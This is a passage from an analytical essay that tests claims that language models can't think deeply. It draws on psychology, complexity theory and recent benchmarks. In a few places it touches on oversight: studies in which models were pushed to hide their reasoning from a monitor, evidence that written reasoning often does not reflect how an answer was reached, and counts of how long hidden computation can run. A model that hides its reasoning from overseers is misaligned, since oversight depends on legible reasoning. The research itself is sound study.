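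Both statements can be true of different problems. A Sudoku solution is easy to check, but a claim that a chess move forces a win may not be, because the checker has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply and so on. Aaronson's remark therefore doesn't apply to chess, Lunt's main example.

The appendix's conclusion is also too strong. We may be unable to prove that a strategy is the best possible, but we can find out whether it beats other strategies just by playing some games, which is how people judge chess players.

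### Discovering heuristics and using them

Lunt's better argument is about how much computation it takes to find an insight compared with using it. The main evidence is the training of AlphaGo Zero. The program's neural network started with random weights, so its early play was close to random. For each position, the network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these to look ahead along the promising lines, and usually settled on a better move than the network would have picked alone. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. This made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated through millions of games.

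Lunt, who counts only the training as deep thinking, infers that an AI that could think deeply about a new problem would have to run the way AlphaGo Zero was trained. (Whether language models can learn at the time of use is a question for a later section.)

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go after training on a tiny fraction of the game's possible positions. Five million games of 200 moves each would contain a billion positions, while Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal ones. The training was therefore not an exponential search, and it did not find perfect play. If deep thinking works like this training, it takes a lot of computation but is not "non-polynomial" in any useful sense.

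Lunt's estimate that training took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as playing one game also looks far too high, and Lunt shows no working for it. If training consisted of millions of games, and each took about as much computation as a game takes the finished program, the ratio should be in the millions. Adjusting the weights takes additional computation, but with five million games it would have to take at least 2,000 times as much as all the games together to reach even the lower end of Lunt's range. The ratio could be several billion if the finished network chose each move in a single run, with no search, while the training games used a thousand or more runs per move, but that would compare training with a much weaker player.

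A ratio in the millions is still enormous. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play five million. But this ratio is for one particular achievement, reaching superhuman Go from nothing but the rules. Smaller insights can take much less computation. One person in Lunt's board-game experiment kept losing her pieces in a game she had never seen before, then worked out a strategy and won, all within her first game.

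### A million times more computing power

Lunt guessed that deep thinking would require an AI at least a million times more powerful than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. If the available computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, a rate Lunt took from the *AI 2027* forecast, a million-fold increase takes about 17 years. But Lunt called the million a "very rough guess", and changing it by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by eight and a half years.

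The corrected AlphaGo Zero ratio happens to be close to a million, but this does little to support the guess, because AlphaGo Zero had to discover everything itself, whereas a language model starts with much of what people have already worked out. Lunt thinks such knowledge is one of the two things that make some researchers better than others at finding breakthroughs, so it should also reduce the computation a model needs to make discoveries.

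It is also unclear what amount of computation Lunt was multiplying by a million. If it was the amount used for one quick answer, developers can already reach a millionfold increase. A thousand copies of a model working on a problem for an hour use 3.6 million times as much computation as one copy working for a second. Whether the extra computation leads to new ideas has to be tested, but developers don't need to wait 17 years for hardware to improve before trying it. If Lunt was multiplying all the computation a company can spend on a problem, the guess is much more pessimistic, and Lunt offers no calculation to support it.

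Lunt's disagreement with people who expect more from language models is mostly about scale. In a comment, Lunt accepted that "basically any architecture is technically sufficient if you scale it up enough", and argued only that the scale required was too high. That is easier to defend than the claim that there is a fundamental difference in time complexity. Finding a good heuristic usually takes far more work than applying it, for people as well as machines, and whoever finds one can pass it on to others, who don't have to repeat the search. A system that does very little computation on each question will therefore mostly use heuristics that somebody has already found.

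Sometimes progress is limited by how long experiments take rather than by computation. AlphaGo Zero could learn in days because a computer can simulate Go quickly and perfectly. Lunt points out that nobody can simulate the human body or the economy that way, so an AI working on them would learn much more slowly. Human researchers have to wait for the same experiments.

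## Is it the same as slow thinking, or as deep processing in psychology?

Lunt's distinction sounds like two older ones in psychology, but it matches neither. One separates fast thinking from slow thinking, and the other separates "shallow" from "deep" processing of what a person reads or hears. Critics have attacked both older distinctions for decades, and some of their objections also apply to Lunt's.

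### Fast and slow thinking

Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005 to measure how readily people override a tempting first answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the total $1.20.

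Daniel Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), explained such mistakes with two "systems". System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and it produces the answer of 10 cents. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. It could catch the mistake, but people often don't bother to use it. Kahneman wrote about the systems almost as characters but warned readers that they are fictitious.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich gave a stricter version of the theory in 2013. They preferred to speak of two types of processing rather than two systems, because "systems" suggests two separate parts of the brain. Type 2 processing needs working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. Type 1 processing doesn't need it and runs automatically once triggered. They said that speed and lack of awareness often accompany Type 1 processing but don't define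 it. They also rejected the common idea that Type 1 processing causes all the errors and Type 2 processing gives all the right answers. For example, a chess master can see a good move instantly, and anyone can reason slowly to a false conclusion.

### Which of the two is deep?

Most people who write about AI treat slow thinking as deep thinking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, assigns a model's direct answers to System 1 and its "deliberative" step-by-step reasoning to System 2. Product names such as Deep Think use "deep" in the same way.

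Lunt's first post nearly reverses the idea that deep thinking is slow thinking, or System 2. According to a footnote, shallow thinking covers all of System 2 and some of System 1, while deep thinking is only the part of System 1 that people use when they focus.

| Activity | System | If slow means deep | Lunt's first definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 1 | Shallow | Shallow |
| Long multiplication on paper | 2 | Deep | Shallow |
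| Checking a legal argument line by line | 2 | Deep | Shallow |
| An idea that suddenly comes to someone absorbed in a problem | 1 | Shallow | Deep |

"Focused" System 1 thinking fits awkwardly into the psychologists' theory, because focusing on a problem uses working memory, which is the defining feature of Type 2 thinking. Perhaps Lunt means that conscious effort keeps the problem in mind while the useful connection forms outside awareness. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe found some evidence for this in 1987, when they had people rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings climbed gradually on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until shortly before the solution. So people don't seem to notice an insight approaching, which fits Lunt's comparison with a muse, though it doesn't show that the unconscious mind was searching all that time.

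In the second post, Lunt said that the distinction "isn't quite the same" as the one between System 1 and System 2. Someone had commented on Scott Alexander's blog that language models can only do System 1 thinking and won't become superintelligent until they can do System 2. Alexander replied that System 2 is basically a specialised kind of System 1. Lunt agreed, and added that models can do both kinds "as long as they're both shallow thinking".

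Trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem are a reasonable test of the commenter's claim that models are stuck in System 1. But solving them takes only a line of school algebra, so they can't test Lunt's claim.

### Trick questions, then and now

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used 150 new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, because models had probably seen the originals along with their answers. A third were versions of the bat-and-ball problem. Another third were problems such as how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 (still 7 hours). The rest were about doubling. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full on day 59, though 30 comes to mind first.

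The researchers gave the questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and to 455 people. The earliest models mostly gave wrong answers of no particular kind, often because they didn't understand the question, and models began falling for the trap only later.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
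| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working without being asked, so it looked as if they had acquired something like System 2. But when the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer with no reasoning, GPT-4 still got 88% right, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as before. When they told GPT-3 to use algebra, it fell for the trap only 29% of the time, but mostly because it made algebra mistakes instead. Its correct answers rose only to 28%.

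GPT-3 also improved a lot when the prompt included solved examples. Two examples raised its score on the questions about jackets from 2% to 92%. But the answer to those questions is always a duration that appears in the question, and the answer to the doubling questions is always the total minus one, so a model can learn to pass this test without reflecting.

So can people. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) made people answer the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure while holding something else in memory, and then let them reconsider. Many of those who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time. Familiarity seems to help too. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave 473 adults two sets of four trick questions, one from a published test and one newly assembled. On the published set, people gave the tempting wrong answer 34% of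 the time to questions they hadn't seen before and 16% of the time to those they had. (People who remember seeing such puzzles may also just be better at them.)

The same researchers had language models play participants in the study and told each model, among other things, how reflective its character was. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking, answered all eight questions correctly for every character, giving over 15,000 correct answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tempting wrong answer once in 2,400 answers, half of them with reasoning switched off. People answered the newly assembled questions correctly only 36% of the time.

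Some other models did give the tempting answers, and they gave them more often when they reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 2% of the time with thinking off and 17% with it on, and DeepSeek V4-Pro went from 1% to 13%. If reasoning caught System 1's mistakes, we would expect these rates to fall. My best reading is that the models were playing an unreflective character, and reasoning gave them room to work out what that character would get wrong.

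Weatherhead and colleagues did not test that explanation, but every model was playing a role, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would be fooled without one.

Even a model that never writes any reasoning can pass. TypeSafe built Jev as a general "System One" that picks from a list of options in a single call. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned the 150 questions from 2022 into multiple choice, and Jev got 99% right. It also got 96% on versions without the trap, where the obvious answer is correct, so it wasn't just avoiding obvious answers. Multiple choice makes the task easier, because Jev only has to check each option against the question. The questions have also been public for years, which may have helped.

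Jev instead had trouble using one result to get another within a single call. In a simple game, two players each choose an action, and a table shows what each combination pays. To choose well, a player often has to predict the opponent's choice and then find the best reply. In games where the action with the best average payoff was the wrong choice, Jev was right 33% of the time, no better than chance. When told what the opponent would do, it was right 98% of the time, so a tempting wrong answer was not enough to make it fail. It could also usually predict the opponent if asked in a separate call, and when the researchers gave it its own prediction, it was right 94% of the time. The label "System 1" would have suggested that the tempting answer was the problem.

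A model can also pass a trick question because it has learned to expect tricks. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 such riddles, for example by having the cowboy leave on Monday. Nine models, all with extended reasoning off, got 85% of the real riddles right but only 51% of the altered ones, mostly because they kept finding tricks that were no longer there. A hundred people got 51% of the real riddles right and 81% of the altered ones. A later section covers the larger question of whether models respond to the wording of a problem more than to its structure.

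### Do the features of slow thinking go together?

The main criticism of dual-process theory is that it groups together features that often occur separately. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul made this criticism in 2009, as did David Melnikoff and John Bargh in 2018. Keren and Schul also argued that the theories were too vague to test. If thinking can be fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, effortless or effortful, and uncontrolled or controlled, there are 16 possible combinations. A theory with two kinds of thinking is correct only if nearly all thought falls into just two of them, and Melnikoff and Bargh argued that nobody had shown that it does.

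Counterexamples are easy to find. A skilled typist starts typing on purpose and can stop at will, but hardly thinks about each key. Someone who lies awake worrying is conscious of worrying and finds it exhausting, but can't stop.

Defenders of the theory, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that their critics had attacked a version they didn't hold. They argued that one defining feature is enough to separate two types of processing, and that the other features only need to accompany it some of the time. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory less useful for drawing conclusions from speed. If only working memory defines Type 2 processing, a slow answer doesn't establish that someone reasoned well, or even consciously.

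The defining feature of Type 2 processing, its use of working memory, is also hard to apply to a language model. A chain of thought works somewhat like a person's notes, which makes it look like Type 2 processing. But a model that answers at once also reads stored results from the key-value cache, and it can work out an intermediate step without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. It isn't clear which of these should count as working memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sensibly treats the two systems as a useful metaphor rather than as sharply separate modules.

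Models, like people, take longer on harder problems. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the number of tokens OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B writes on arithmetic problems rises with difficulty much as people's response times do, whether its reasoning effort is set to low, medium or high. The length of a chain of thought is therefore a reasonable measure of effort. But arithmetic is Lunt's standard example of shallow thinking, so effort can't be what Lunt means by depth.

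Extra effort also doesn't reliably make a model's judgement less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 30 short decision problems covering six biases that psychologists have found in people. Each problem came in two versions differing only in an irrelevant detail, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it. If a model's reasoning worked like System 2 correcting System 1, the irrelevant detail should affect its answers less as it reasoned more.

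Reasoning didn't reduce the models' biases in this experiment. In all four model families, the reasoning model was slightly more affected than its counterpart without reasoning, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally affected whether it wrote no reasoning or several hundred tokens. Irrelevant numbers moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's, by an average of about 16% of the answer scale, but rewording a choice moved them in the opposite direction from people's, by about 34%. The experiment used five problems per bias and mostly 2025 models that wrote at most a few thousand tokens, so it can't rule out that longer reasoning by newer models would help. It also tests a stronger theory than the one Evans and Stanovich defend, since they never claimed that deliberate thought always removes bias.

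### Deep processing and memory

Memory researchers use "deep" in another sense. In the early 1970s, most of them explained remembering and forgetting by separate short-term and long-term stores. In 1972, Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart proposed that memory depends instead on how a person first processes something. A reader can attend to how a word looks, how it sounds or what it means. Craik and Lockhart called the analysis of meaning deeper and argued that it leaves a longer-lasting memory. In their view, merely repeating a word to oneself keeps it available for the moment but does little to help one remember it later.

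In 1975, Craik and Endel Tulving published ten experiments that tested the idea. In the first, they asked people a question and then showed them a word for a fifth of a second. Some questions were about the word's appearance ("Is it in capital letters?"), some about its sound ("Does it rhyme with *weight*?") and some about its meaning, such as whether it would fit into a given sentence. Afterwards, the participants unexpectedly had to pick out the words they had seen from a longer list. When the answer to the question was yes, they recognised fewer than 20% of the words they had checked for capitals and 96% of those they had checked against a sentence.

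Questions about meaning also took longer to answer, so perhaps the extra time explained the better memory. To test this, Craik and Tulving designed a slow task about appearance. Participants had to decide whether a word matched a pattern of consonants and vowels. For example, "brain" matches consonant, consonant, vowel, vowel, consonant. This took about 1.7 seconds, while fitting a word into a sentence took about 0.8 seconds. People still remembered 82% of the words from the quicker sentence task, compared with 57% from the pattern task.

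That result counts against equating slow thinking with deep thinking. But depth in this sense also differs from Lunt's. Seeing that "friend" fits into "He met a ___ in the street" takes less than a second and requires no new insight, so Lunt would call it shallow. If deep processing just means using what words mean as well as how they look, an ordinary answer from a language model already involves it.

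### The trouble with levels

Alan Baddeley raised the best-known objection in 1978. Craik and Lockhart said that people remember some words better because they process them more deeply, but nobody could measure depth except by seeing which words people remembered. This made the explanation circular, because any result could be made to fit. If people remembered the words from some task unexpectedly well, researchers could conclude that the task must have been deep after all. Processing time would have been an independent measure, but Craik and Tulving's experiment had ruled it out.

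Another problem was that the better kind of processing depends on the test. Donald Morris, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks showed this in 1977. On an ordinary recognition test, people did better with words they had judged by meaning (84%) than with words they had judged by rhyme (63%), which counts as "shallow" processing. But when the researchers asked people to pick out words that rhymed with the ones they had studied, they did better with the words they had judged by rhyme (49%) than with those they had judged by meaning (33%).

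Much of the idea survived, including the finding that thinking about what something means usually helps people remember it. That effect is large and easy to reproduce. Craik and Tulving had already moved towards more specific explanations, such as how richly a person connects a word with other knowledge. In one of their experiments, people remembered a word better if it completed an elaborate sentence than if it completed a short one, even though both tasks were about meaning. Morris and colleagues added the principle that people remember best when they think about the material in the same way at study and at test.

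In 1978 John Seamon and Susan Virostek partly avoided the circularity by asking one group of people to rank tasks by how deeply they made a person process a word. The ranking predicted how well a different group would remember words after doing those tasks. Because the ranking came before the memory test, the test could have proved it wrong. But the ranking measured only what people consider deep, and Craik acknowledged in 2002 that the field still had no objective measure.

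Baddeley's objection applies to the claim that language models can't think deeply whenever someone decides which problems required deep thinking only after seeing how the model did. A sceptic can reclassify each problem the model solves as shallow, and an enthusiast can call any impressive answer deep. Both are using the model's success or failure to measure depth, so they can't also use it as evidence about whether the model thinks deeply.

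Lunt's idea of testing models on randomly generated games avoids this, because it defines what counts as deep thinking before anyone sees how a model does. Other kinds of depth are easier to measure independently. Researchers can count the dependent steps a problem requires, or work out how many moves ahead a player looked, without checking whether the answer was right.

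## Do language models compute too few steps in a row?

Lunt's complaint about the design of language models is mostly that they compute too few steps in which each depends on the one before. The network has a fixed number of layers and no recurrence, meaning that later layers don't feed back into earlier ones. That limits what a model can work out for a single token, but a model that writes out its working can take as many steps as it has room to write. It is harder to determine how well models use that room.

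### From 27 to 1 in 111 steps

Lunt's example comes from the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule for positive whole numbers: an even number is halved, and an odd number is tripled and increased by one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. Starting from 27, the sequence goes 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94, climbs to 9,232 at step 77 and reaches 1 at step 111. Lunt thought a model might complete "23 + 15 =" in a single pass, but not a sentence asking for the number of steps from 27 to 1, unless it had memorised the answer.

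The model may well have memorized the answer for 27, because 27 is the textbook example of a small number with a long Collatz path. An obscure number would be a fairer test, because the model would have to do the whole calculation before writing the first digit of its answer. If each layer did one step, a 96-layer network starting from 27 would get as far as 23, with 15 steps left to reach 1.

But a layer can do more than one step. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so a halving always follows, and a network that did both at once would need 70 steps for the path from 27. It could save more steps with a table. The effect of the next ten combined steps depends only on the remainder when the number is divided by 1,024, so a table with 1,024 rows can replace ten steps with one lookup, a multiplication and an addition. The path then takes about seven lookups. Width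 can therefore partly make up for missing depth, which fits poorly with Lunt's view that models are too wide. However, doubling the number of steps per lookup squares the size of the table, and it is unclear whether training would ever find such a table.

The problem is easy when the model writes out the steps as "1: 82, 2: 41, 3: 124" and so on, because each pass only has to help with one small sum and a counter. At about eight tokens per step, the text is roughly 900 tokens long. By the end, a model with 40 layers has gone through about 36,000 layers one after another.

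Layers are a crude unit for counting steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead counted elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes ten such operations in a row, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. By this count, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B performs at most 11,662 operations in a row per token. The minimum needed may be lower, since there may be a quicker way to compute the same thing. Many of the operations only add up long lists, so the figure isn't a count of reasoning steps.

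### What one pass can't do, in theory

Theorists ask what happens when the problem gets longer and the network stays the same. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups according to a list. If the list has a million swaps, following the ball one swap at a time takes a million steps in a row. A faster method combines each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combines those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This takes only about 20 rounds, but a longer list needs more rounds, and the network's number of layers is fixed.

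The relevant class of problems is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the input's length. Each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, which are easy to do in parallel. Theorists widely believe that the cup problem is outside it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

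Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add. Here *n* is the length of the input:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | The cup problem, and anything else that needs only a fixed set of states to keep track of |
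| About *n*² | Whether a route of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs of the positive results show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. A Turing machine stores its data on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it uses attention to search its record of earlier moves for what the machine last wrote in the relevant place.

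*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that store numbers with fixed precision. In its experiments, written steps also helped small networks with few layers on problems of this kind.

Running the model many times in parallel is a poor substitute for one long chain of thought. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones, for example in determining whether two points in a network are connected.

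In Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems, the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. Their positive results also assume three changes to an ordinary transformer: attention is idealised, so that each attention unit divides its attention equally among some positions and ignores the rest; a position can't attend to itself; and the network can rescale a chosen part of a vector instead of all of it. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these three changes, but they depend on conjectures such as the one about the cup problem.

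The limits also apply only as inputs grow without bound. For any particular length, a large enough network can solve the problem in one pass, even if it has to store every answer. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. With an input of 10,000 tokens, *n*² steps would require writing 100 million tokens.

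Even so, the theory largely refutes the argument that 96 layers make certain problems impossible for language models. The survey reports that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can imitate any Turing machine, so in principle it could run any search or training procedure that Lunt would call deep. Lunt mostly argues that this would be too slow, which the result does not rule out.

### The brain's hundred steps

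Brain researchers made a similar argument long before language models. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds for each operation, yet people recognise a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do this in about 100 steps in a row, with a huge number of neurons working at the same time.

The commenter joseph_c used a version of this argument against Lunt. People take about 200 milliseconds to react consciously, and a neuron needs about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so a reaction involves a chain of at most 200 neurons. On this view, the brain is much wider than GPT-3 and possibly shallower. The commenter who disliked the terms "shallow" and "deep" went further and said that language models are not nearly wide enough, so they represent problems poorly.

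Lunt was surely right to reply, "I expect humans are not doing deep thinking in a 200 ms conscious reaction." Lunt added that 200 steps allow for more in a recurrent network, where signals can go in any direction, than in a network where they only go forward, and that deep thinking probably involves much longer chains of firing.

The reply also weakens Lunt's own argument, because writing a single token is roughly the model's equivalent of a person's quick reaction. At 500 to 1,000 neural steps a second, a person can take 1.8 to 3.6 million steps in a row in an hour of thought. A model with 61 layers, like the larger DeepSeek-V4, goes through 1.8 million layers while writing about 30,000 tokens. Layers and neurons do such different things that we can't use these totals to judge whether people or models think more deeply, but the totals give no reason to believe that models compute too few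 steps in a row.

A better reason to think people have an advantage is that the brain can carry on from whatever state it is in, without having to put its results into words every few dozen steps.

### What later tokens can and cannot use

The argument about "memory wiping" was really about this. The key-value cache stores earlier results, so Lunt's picture of someone who forgets everything except the words on the page is wrong. But reading stored results is different from continuing a computation, and Lunt made a better point about this later in the discussion.

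Lunt imagined a model reading an angry piece of text. At some layer, say the 20th, the network detects that the text is hostile and finds weaker signs that it is about politics, but passes on only the hostility. When the next token is "Trump", the 20th layer has to work out from scratch whether the text is political. Lunt thought that in a brain, whatever handles politics would already be slightly active.

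Another commenter answered that the 21st layer can read everything the 20th passed on at earlier positions. Lunt then asked whether the network therefore needs more layers as the text gets longer. If the 20th layer produces a suspicion at one token, the network can build on it at a later token only from the 21st layer onward, and can build on that result at a still later token only from the 22nd onward.

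Lunt was right about this restriction. The cache gives a model a lot to read but hardly any more steps in a row. Without writing anything down, a 61-layer model can't build on its own results more than about 61 times, whether it has read a hundred tokens or a million. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gemma 3 27B, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to a chain of more than 11,000.

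Daniel Kokotajlo came up with the example of the person who learns to think straight into a text file. He agreed that the lack of recurrence probably holds models back a good deal, but wasn't convinced they would need recurrence to become superhuman programmers.

Lunt accepted that such a design could work in theory, but objected again to the repeated computation. Kokotajlo replied that the first viable aeroplanes were also terrible compared with today's. By then they agreed about what a transformer can do in principle but disagreed about how much the inefficiency matters, which only measurements can settle.

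### How far models get without writing

In December 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve when it has to answer immediately, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a person three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months. A model estimated the human times, so the three and a half minutes is approximate.

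A follow-up post from January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, isolates dependent steps better. One of its questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each lookup is called a "hop". Greenblatt chose the questions so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

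| Model, answering immediately | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four hops. The Gemini scores are the least certain, because nobody outside Google can switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. This may have lowered the scores, and there is a small chance the model sometimes reasoned without the software showing it.

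Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 written after each question in the prompt. Adding the numbers raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no results of the model's computation, so they can't carry information from the network's last layers back to its first. They only give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, which evidently helped a lot.

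A shortage of layers doesn't fully explain the failures either. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts, so it only had to look them up in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. When it had to recall the facts itself, though, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31% of two-hop questions correctly. The network clearly has enough layers for three lookups in a row, but it often fails to use one fact from its weights to retrieve another. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this failure to a mismatch between the forms in which different layers represent information.

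How a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes giving models, including GPT-4o, extra training on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Claude 3.5 Haiku was combining two very familiar facts when it got from Dallas to Austin through Texas.

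Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The test gave the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the others was born. Most models did little better than the 33% they would get by guessing among the three years. Models seem to become able to answer such questions only at larger scale.

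*Physics of Language Models* also points out that the benefits of hidden and written steps multiply. A model that can do two hops for every step it writes can reason twice as far in the same amount of text as a model that can do only one. Depth within a pass therefore still helps a model that writes out its reasoning.

### Does the written reasoning do the work?

If a model uses written steps to do more computation in a row than its layers allow, those steps should affect its answers, but often they don't. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) took models' chains of thought on maths problems and slightly changed the numbers in one step at a time. They then made the model answer immediately and measured how much its confidence in its original answer had changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second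 test matters because a step that double-checks an earlier result makes a difference only if that result is wrong.

On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, had almost no effect, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Even some steps in which a model appeared to check its work made no difference. When researchers introduced errors earlier, the model sometimes wrote a correct check and then gave the wrong answer anyway. Removing the half of the steps with the least effect mostly preserved accuracy, while removing the most influential steps quickly ruined it.

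The researchers also trained a model on the shortened reasoning. Its accuracy on held-out problems from that set stayed at 88%, while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly what was left. The reduction was a third.)

These problems were fairly easy for such models, and a model that can nearly get the answer from the start has little need for written steps. Theory suggests that those steps must carry real information only when the computation is too long for a single pass through the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments on tasks that models can do well only with a chain of thought. Researchers tried to get the models to hide what they were doing from a program that read their reasoning, but the models struggled to.

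Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes stronger doubts. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls the written steps "mumblings" that help a model retrieve something useful, as a person might mutter to jog their memory. In 2025 his laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In an earlier experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked about as well as readable reasoning. William Merrill, who worked on that experiment and on the theory of written steps, told the magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is "meaningful in any sense".

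Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying the company's model reasons "like a human would". He pointed to the published reasoning behind the model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. But OpenAI had published only a summary of that reasoning, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

The dots are weaker evidence than they seem. Like Greenblatt's counting, they let a model do more work in parallel, but a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it can't pass on an intermediate result. Dots could replace written reasoning only on problems that don't need a long chain of steps. Kambhampati's result is harder to dismiss, although it comes from one kind of task. It supports the view that a chain of thought can be useful without accurately describing how the model got its answer.

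People's accounts of their own thinking have the same weakness. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position when asked why they chose it, and nearly all denied that the position had mattered.

### Models that loop

Engineers can also give a network more steps without having it generate more text. A looped model sends its working vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, which loops through all its layers. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), the smaller Ouro model uses its 24 layers four times, which gives it 96 stages per token, as many as GPT-3, with less than a hundredth of the weights. Another model, Huginn,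 has two layers at the start, four in the middle that it normally runs 32 times, and two at the end, for a total of 132 stages.

Ouro can also vary the number of loops it runs for each token. After each loop, it estimates the probability that it should stop, so it can use fewer loops on an easy token (described in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026).

The extra stages help. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. They improved by using knowledge better, not by storing more of it. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares the two designs at the same size and amount of training. Looping only the middle layers, as Huginn does, brought the clearest improvement, especially in mathematics. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*,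 looping also helped models combine two facts, because it converts the output of later layers into a form that earlier layers can use.

A model that loops four times is still in TC⁰, because four is a fixed number. To follow the ball through longer lists of swaps, the model would need more loops, though their number would have to grow only slowly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped model can do anything a chain of thought without random choices can do, given as many loops as the chain has written steps. When that number grows only logarithmically, the looped model can do strictly more. One reason is that a loop updates every position in the text, while a written step adds a single token.

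Some proposed designs would allow far longer hidden computations. Take a model with 60 layers that works through 10,000 tokens, and count each use of a layer as one step. From the formulas in Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the longest chains that never pass through readable text are roughly as follows:

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
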